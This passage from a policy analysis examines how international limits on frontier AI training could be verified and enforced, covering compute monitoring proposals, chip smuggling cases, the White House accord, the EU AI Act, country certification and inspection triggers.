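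MIRI's plan, set out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), is meant to be quicker. Engineers could add the equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months, at under 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally under 1 per cent. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between machines. The operator keeps the records, and the foreign inspectors receive only a *hash* of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the record. The inspectors later pick records at random. Each side supplies its own computers, which rerun the work in a sealed room, compare the results, and release only the answer that both sides agreed in advance to disclose.

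Random checks can catch a large violation even when they are rare. Suppose inspectors rerun one record in a thousand and a forbidden training run has left 5,000 records. The chance that they miss every one is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. Cankaya argues that this favours the inspectors, because a government hiding a violation has to avoid discovery every time. However, the calculation covers only work that the devices recorded, so the system still needs a way to find undeclared chips.

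Finding the cause of a mismatch is the harder part. It could be cheating, a faulty component, or a bug in the inspectors' software. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, so if one check in a million failed by accident, inspectors would get at least one false alarm every day. A cheating government could then dismiss a real alarm as another malfunction. If inspectors instead treated every malfunction as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. The two sides would need to test the system until they knew its usual errors, and agree in advance how to respond to an alarm.

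*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, discusses approaches based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. The group, which includes Chinese and Western researchers, treats these as complementary and does not commit to one system. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that more research and testing are needed to find ones both countries would accept. The paper's technical claims are modest, but a method that researchers from both countries have worked on may be easier to negotiate than one developed by the other side alone.

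The fifth plan is for companies rather than states. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computation, sort it into categories such as serving customers and research that makes models more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In one invented example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of a company's compute. A company that had promised to slow down could use the published totals to show that this share had fallen.

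Internal records like these finally exposed Soviet whaling, because the fleets needed accurate figures for their own use. Companies have a similar need, since chips are expensive and managers want to know who is using them. But Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would fail if a company were determined to mislead the auditor. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if the company made considerable efforts to mislead them.

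Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is 6 per cent of a company's compute, a company that appears to meet a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research might really be using 21 per cent, which is still far below 64 per cent. But for a company with 100,000 chips, the same error could hide the use of 6,000 chips, enough for a run of about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. An audit that could verify a general slowdown would therefore be too inaccurate to enforce a ban on individual runs at 10^25 FLOP.

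| Plan | Whom it would check | Main method | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | States | Six independent layers | Staff-based layers nearly ready; technical ones need research |
| Harack and colleagues | States | Monitoring hardware and a shared data centre | Not possible today; feasible after about five years of effort |
| Cankaya | Rival states | Network records, rerun at random | Working draft that invites corrections |
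| Shih and colleagues | The United States and China | Oversight, proof and infrastructure | Varies by mechanism |
| Dean and Larsen | AI companies | Logs checked by an outside auditor | Basic version too weak, by its authors' account |

### What is ready and who disagrees

If governments agreed to it, they could immediately start counting chips, installing cameras, interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and comparing sales records. All of these measures have precedents in other treaties or industries. Most of the technical methods, however, exist only on paper or as early tests. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress.

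Some of the monitoring hardware looks nearly ready. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that monitoring the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the facility's price. Links inside the building carry far more data, so monitoring them would probably have to start gradually.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, because nobody can yet verify what a running data centre is doing. Better tools would let countries turn the data centres back on, so they would give up less by joining a treaty, even if the tools did little to make it stricter.

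Specialists disagree about what to verify. Cankaya argues that a total such as the FLOP used in training reveals too little, because governments may also want to know which model is running and for what purpose, so Cankaya's proposed system records every computing job. A treaty with a simple threshold would require less information and expose fewer secrets but miss dangerous uses of small models.

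The AI Futures Project would first verify that data centres do only *inference* (running finished models) with approved models, and would allow verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into inference-only checks. Checking that training stays within a limit is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue, so governments that would refuse a complete halt might accept an agreement.

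Arms control specialists tend to doubt that technology is the main obstacle to verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) say that politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

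Daley also thinks that better monitoring can make agreement harder. As AI analysis improves, inspectors can infer more secrets from the records they receive, so governments will want to withhold more. Opponents at home can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access. Systems like Cankaya's are designed to avoid this by releasing only agreed answers, but no two rival governments have tested one. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to accept any monitoring.

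Confidentiality can limit what an audit reveals even when the organisations cooperate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let the evaluators see internal data but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see, and a foreign government would probably find that harder than the public does.

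### Detection times and the pace of AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in time for other governments to act. Detection under past treaties on other subjects fell far short of that goal. Scientists took about five years to report the rise in CFC-11, and eighteen years passed between the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme and Pasechnik's defection.

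AI improves too quickly for delays like these. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the *time horizon* of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR measures it mostly on software tasks. At the estimated rate, the time horizon grows by about 9 per cent in two weeks, the interval Dean and Larsen suggest between disclosures, by 78 per cent in the three months of the worked example, and about tenfold in a year, the reporting period under the Montreal Protocol.

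These figures probably overstate what a violator would gain. The trend comes from companies that openly use enormous numbers of chips, and a secret project with 5,000 chips could hardly keep up with it. A longer time horizon is also not a direct measure of danger. But if a treaty had slowed everyone else, even a fraction of that growth would give the violator a lead, and an annual report would reveal that lead too late.

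Inspectors would also need time to investigate after detecting that chips were missing. In the worked example, 5,000 missing chips pass the European threshold after 58 days. If inspectors checked the accounts every month, they would have about four weeks left after the first check to rule out a mistake, find the chips and establish who was using them. If the treaty copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on access, the host government could keep them out of a site for several of those days.

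Stopping a violation of an AI agreement late would achieve less than it did with CFC-11, where closing a plant ended its production. Once a training run is finished, its owner can copy the model to ordinary storage and run it elsewhere on fewer chips than it took to train. Governments that discovered the run afterwards could confiscate the chips and punish those responsible, but they could not be sure they had recovered every copy.

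## Holding governments to account for their AI companies

Finding a forbidden training run is useful only if somebody gets the responsible government to stop it. No treaty limit on training is in force, so the closest evidence of how governments would react comes from rules that already apply to AI companies and their suppliers: American limits on chip exports, a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House, and the European Union's AI Act. None of these makes one government answer to another for what its companies do, but they give some idea of how hard officials look for violations and what they do when they find one.

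### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before they sell the most advanced AI chips to China. China never agreed to this rule, and neither did the countries that smugglers use as stopovers. A government in South-East Asia that lets the chips through therefore breaks no treaty, though the American rule can hardly work without its help.

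Usually, a company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers, tells the seller that it will use them itself, and sends them on to China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Even 10,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the European threshold, if they were all H100s and one organisation had them.

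American prosecutors have brought a series of chip-smuggling cases. In December 2025 they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The prosecution was still legally sound, because the smugglers had no licence. But other governments may wonder why they should spend money blocking exports of a chip that Washington is about to allow.

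In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the group had filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. If this is true, inspectors who count chips by hand will also have to test that the machines work.

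Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Its government said it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would act against companies that used deception to evade them through Singapore. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring anyone who exports American AI chips, or ships them through the country, to give 30 days' notice and get a permit. Earlier that month, newspapers had reported that the US government was drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

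Before July 2025, Malaysian officials had little law of their own to enforce, so their inaction is weak evidence either that they tolerated the chip trade or that they could not stop it. They now have a permit rule. If chips still leave without permits, the number of shipments customs officers open will help show whether Malaysia cannot stop the trade or chooses not to.

Grunewald and Fist noted that the US Commerce Department had one export control officer for the whole of South-East Asia and Australia. One officer cannot check hundreds of warehouses, but the United States could easily afford more officers, so the shortage is at least partly toleration of violations rather than incapacity.

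Chinese companies also had a legal alternative to smuggling. They could rent chips in a foreign data centre and train a model there. American rules did not restrict this until 19 November 2026, when, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an interim rule began requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The new rule will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipments. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but its papers do not show who will use the servers two years later. A Chinese developer might rent servers through a company registered in another country, and the data centre's operator might not look closely at a paying customer. American officials will need records from operators, and often help from the government of the country where the data centre is located.

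### Promises at the White House

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. President Trump called it "morally binding".

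The accord specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). It had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). There is still no penalty for missing that date. The companies also accepted January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

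The dates are an improvement because outsiders can see on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. Shih and colleagues, the Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how to turn goals for AI into concrete claims that somebody can check. The accord's phrase "robust internal controls" is not such a claim. But a company can hire an auditor on time and still learn very little from the audit. The company will choose and pay its auditor, much as whaling governments chose and paid the inspectors on their own ships. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, which would remove part of this problem.

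Even an independent auditor may struggle. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argues that existing security laws would punish careless companies anyway. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage has occurred.

If a company breaks the accord and the government does nothing, the government will find it hard to claim that it couldn't act. In June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. An executive order lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, though Newsday notes that developers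 can decline to take part. Officials can therefore stop a particular model when they want to. But they may not learn of a violation if the company chooses not to report it, so their ability to find violations is much more doubtful than their ability to punish them.

### A binding law with a short record

Unlike the accord, the EU's AI Act is binding. Developers of models above its compute threshold must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that only the Commission can enforce the Act for these models. It has been able to fine their developers only since August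 2026, so there is very little enforcement record to judge.

LawAI found a gap in the reporting duty. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm an AI system causes, so a developer might not have to report a dangerous event that damaged nothing physical. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches count too. But guidelines are not legislation, and a company could argue in court that the Commission has stretched the definition. This would resemble a dispute between two governments over an exemption, except that it would be between a company and its regulator.

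National governments enforce most of the rest of the Act, and many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the responsible authorities, possibly because of slow legislatures and a shortage of experts. The Commission's position on the largest models is more politically difficult, because nearly all the developers it would fine are American and the US administration has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. If the Commission leaves a violation alone, it may have lacked evidence or feared retaliation. Outsiders could better judge which if they knew how many documents it demanded and how many tests it ran.

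The Act does not cover systems that companies supply only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions across its sample. It adds that governments often do not publish their rules for military AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an International AI Organization should certify countries rather than companies, an idea borrowed from international audits of aviation and finance. National regulators would still supervise the companies, and the new organisation would audit the regulators.

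The auditors would check whether a country has written the international standards into its law and can reliably enforce them. They would probably also judge results, as finance auditors do. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which each country would issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence for | Suggested threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a frontier model | More than 10^24 FLOP | Describe the data, training and hardware to the regulator in advance; have the risks evaluated |
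| Being a frontier AI company | Training above a set amount of compute | Show good security; document past compliance |
| Running a large data centre | More than 1,000 specialised chips | Account for every chip bought; refuse unlicensed customers; report those who train frontier models |

A country that failed the audit would lose trade. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and might also refuse to sell it AI chips. To be certified, a country would have to write these bans into its own laws. Governments usually hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this plan, the punishment would already be law in every certified country, so governments that wanted to spare the violator would have to organise to change the law.

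Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the agreement harder to start and could make it fragile. If one very large market left, others might drop their bans rather than lose the trade, and the rest might follow. The import ban would also be hard to apply, because a car part designed with a forbidden model looks like any other car part. Auditors of certified timber handle the same problem by tracking the wood through every firm that handles it. The use of a model would be harder to track, because a firm can use one over the internet and leave no trace in the product.

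As with aviation audits, a country would fail whether its regulators were weak or were protecting its companies. The auditors could find out which by offering help. After Kyrgyzstan did poorly in an aviation audit in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its inspectors on site, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. For AI, the organisation could monitor companies on a government's behalf, so that the government only had to impose the penalties. A government that refused such help when it cost almost nothing could not credibly blame a lack of means.

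### Could it bind the United States or China?

The penalty depends on how much of a country's trade the certified countries control. In the decision model, suppose that tolerating a violation is worth 15, the probability of detection is 0.5, and losing every foreign market would cost 50. The audit makes attribution certain. If countries with a share *s* of those markets impose the ban, the expected penalty is

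*0.5 × s × 50 = 25s*

This exceeds 15 only if *s* is above 0.6. A few small countries could not deter a large one. An effective coalition would have to include most of the violator's important customers, and they would have to give up the violator's AI products. If the violator were the United States, many of them would lose more by doing without American models and chips than the United States would lose by doing without their business.

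The threat to withhold chips has lost much of its force against China because the United States already restricts chip sales there. Certification might work better as a reward, if passing the audit restored China's access to chips. However, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, because governments also restrict them for other reasons. An import ban would also do little to keep out Chinese models that anyone can download for free.

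China could not easily claim that it is unable to supervise its AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. These rules require regulators to know who the developers are, although they were not designed to find secret training runs. If a large Chinese company broke a training limit, other governments would have good reason to suspect that the Chinese government had tolerated it, as they would suspect the US government if a large American company did the same.

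### Inspections that nobody has to request

Certification would judge a government's enforcement in general, but it would not get inspectors into a particular data centre next week. Treaties have relied on challenge inspections for that, yet no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded one under that treaty. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest a way round this problem. Their proposal grew out of a two-day event in April 2026 that used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

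In treaties between two countries, the governments inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with more members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties. This is partly because mutual inspection requires far more arrangements as membership grows. If every member may inspect every other, two members need two sets of arrangements and 100 members need 9,900 (100 × 99). An organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as an enemy's propaganda.

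International organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other. But two-country treaties contained all ten clauses against interfering with spy satellites and other national means of surveillance, and all seven bans on hiding things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty with many members should include such protections, because governments will probably watch power use and chip movements with their own equipment.

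These counts describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how well those provisions worked. In the larger treaties, more than half of the cases did not use an organisation's inspectors. The data therefore show that an international inspectorate for AI would be fairly normal, but give little reason to expect it to catch more violations.

Under the Uppsala proposal, a permanent network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, as well as information volunteered by data centres. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and others on request. If the network detected a large enough compute anomaly, such as power use that did not fit a site's declared chips, an inspection would start automatically, so no government would have to accuse another or reveal how it learned of a possible violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that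 this matters most when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, because other governments have tended to avoid demanding inspections in such cases.

They see three weaknesses in the comparison with arms control. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it largely establishes that a government has broken the treaty, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so a treaty organisation would struggle to hire and keep such engineers. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so much in 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

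False alarms could be at least as serious a problem. Suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flags one check in a thousand. That is 52,000 checks and 52 false alarms a year. If there is one real violation a year and the network has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, only about one inspection in 59 will find a violation. Governments would soon tire of admitting foreign inspectors who found nothing. A violator could also cause anomalies at innocent sites to keep the inspectors busy.

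The treaty could require two warning signs before an inspection, perhaps from power data and chip records. If each gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks and the false alarms are unrelated, both will occur together once in a million checks, or about once in 19 years. But if each sign has a 90 per cent chance of appearing when there is a real violation, requiring both lowers the chance of noticing one from 90 to 81 per cent. In practice the false alarms would often be related, because a data centre that expands and files its paperwork late would trigger both.

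Inspectors could also first ask the operator for records and travel only if the records did not explain the anomaly. If records explained nine out of ten false alarms, inspectors would make about five wasted trips instead of 52. But the request would warn a guilty operator, so the operator would have to reply within days. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work.

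An automatic trigger also cannot force a government to open the building, just as the request for a special inspection could not force North Korea to. Combining the two plans might help if a country that refused an automatic inspection lost its certification, and therefore some of its trade, without a separate vote. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, because it could start a trade dispute.

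### Cutting off chips and protecting informants

Governments could also punish a violation by withholding new chips, which would not require any certification. Few companies make advanced chips, so a few exporting countries could act quickly. Malaysia introduced its permits shortly after reports that the United States might limit chip sales to it, which suggests that the threat can work on a country that wants to build data centres.

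Withholding chips from a country mainly limits the growth of its stock. If a country with 100,000 chips planned to have 200,000 within a year, an embargo would keep it at 100,000, but it would not stop a secret training run on 5,000 of those. A long embargo also gives the country more reason to make its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to count.

Employees who report a violation would need legal protection. *Radical Optionality* proposes this for employees of leading AI companies who report dangers to the appropriate government offices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would let inspectors stationed at laboratories and data centres question staff.

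These protections are weakest when the employee's own government is the violator. American law gives some immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official to report a suspected crime, but it does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. In many countries, an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a state project could be charged with espionage. A treaty could require members to treat reports to its inspectors as lawful, and other members could offer informants asylum. A government running a secret project might ignore the reporting rule, but it could not as easily stop other members from granting asylum.

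Shipping offers a partial precedent for rewarding informants. In oil pollution cases, American courts can give up to half of the fine to the people who reported the pollution, and foreign sailors have received such rewards for informing on foreign ships. But those sailors gave their evidence in an American port, where the courts already had jurisdiction over the ship. An engineer at a secret data centre would have to leave the country first, and perhaps get a family out too.

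### When restraint pays

The argument so far has assumed that governments will want an agreement. In the November 2026 article *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they propose constraints that outsiders can verify and audit, covering both the development and the deployment of such AI.

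A simple game shows when restraint could be rational. Suppose each country scores 10 if both hold back, 5 if both race, 15 if it races alone, and 0 if only the other races. Racing is then better whatever the other country does. Now suppose any racing creates a danger, such as losing control of an AI system, that lowers both countries' scores by 8. The table gives one country's scores after this reduction.

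| | Other country shows restraint | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 10 | −8 |
| Race | 7 | −3 |

A country now does better to show restraint if the other does, but it should still race if the other races. If *q* is the probability that the other country shows restraint, restraint is the better choice only when 10*q* − 8(1 − *q*) is greater than 7*q* − 3(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above 0.625. Inspections help because they can make each country more confident that the other is showing restraint. A government that doubts the danger, or values the lead much more highly than these payoffs assume, will race however good the inspections are.

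Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, reaches a similar view from experience in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that governments comply out of self-interest. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, including unusual growth in computing and AI systems that do more and more AI research by themselves. When the signs appeared, developers would have to slow or pause particular work.

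Wagman's warning signs and the Uppsala triggers lead to different responses. An inspection after a false alarm wastes a few days, while a pause after a false alarm could set a company back months. Governments would therefore want stronger evidence before a pause, and might get it by inspecting first. If AI is improving as quickly as METR estimates, the inspection would have to be very fast.

### Sovereignty, secrets and powerful exceptions

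Many governments will object to foreigners grading their laws. Trager and colleagues answer that each country could choose how to meet the standards, and that the bans would rest on ordinary national trade laws. A poor country that had no part in writing the standards and could lose access to AI products would not feel very free to choose. Trager and colleagues would give such countries seats on the organisation's board and reserve others for the leaders in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Poorer countries would then have a say, but probably too few votes to protect themselves from a standard that suited the leaders.

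Secrecy is a harder problem. Trager and colleagues would have each country's own regulator examine its companies' models, so that foreign inspectors don't learn how to build the best ones. They expect countries would sometimes recommend a safety standard without revealing the research behind it. The arrangement protects companies from foreign spies, but it makes the audit depend on the regulator's honesty. It would suit a government that had trouble controlling its companies. If the government had ordered the violation, however, its regulator would help hide it, as the inspectors on Soviet whaling ships did.

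The plan also leaves out AI that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence agencies, because Trager and colleagues expect agreement on military systems to be slower and more difficult. They hope that civilian rules will provide practice for military ones. Until military rules exist, a government could move a forbidden training run into its defence ministry and claim the exemption. Other governments could not easily challenge the claim, because a defence ministry is unlikely to publish its training plans in the way that Japan published a research plan, which judges could compare with its catch.

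The largest countries may escape punishment under any rules. Referring violations to the UN Security Council would not help, since the United States and China both have vetoes. The five permanent members have generally shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but they compete on AI. Trade bans avoid the veto because each country imposes its own. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major countries could start the scheme and let the trade rules draw in others. If neither the United States nor China joined, the scheme could not limit what their companies trained at home, but it could make it harder for those companies to move a training run to a country with weaker rules.
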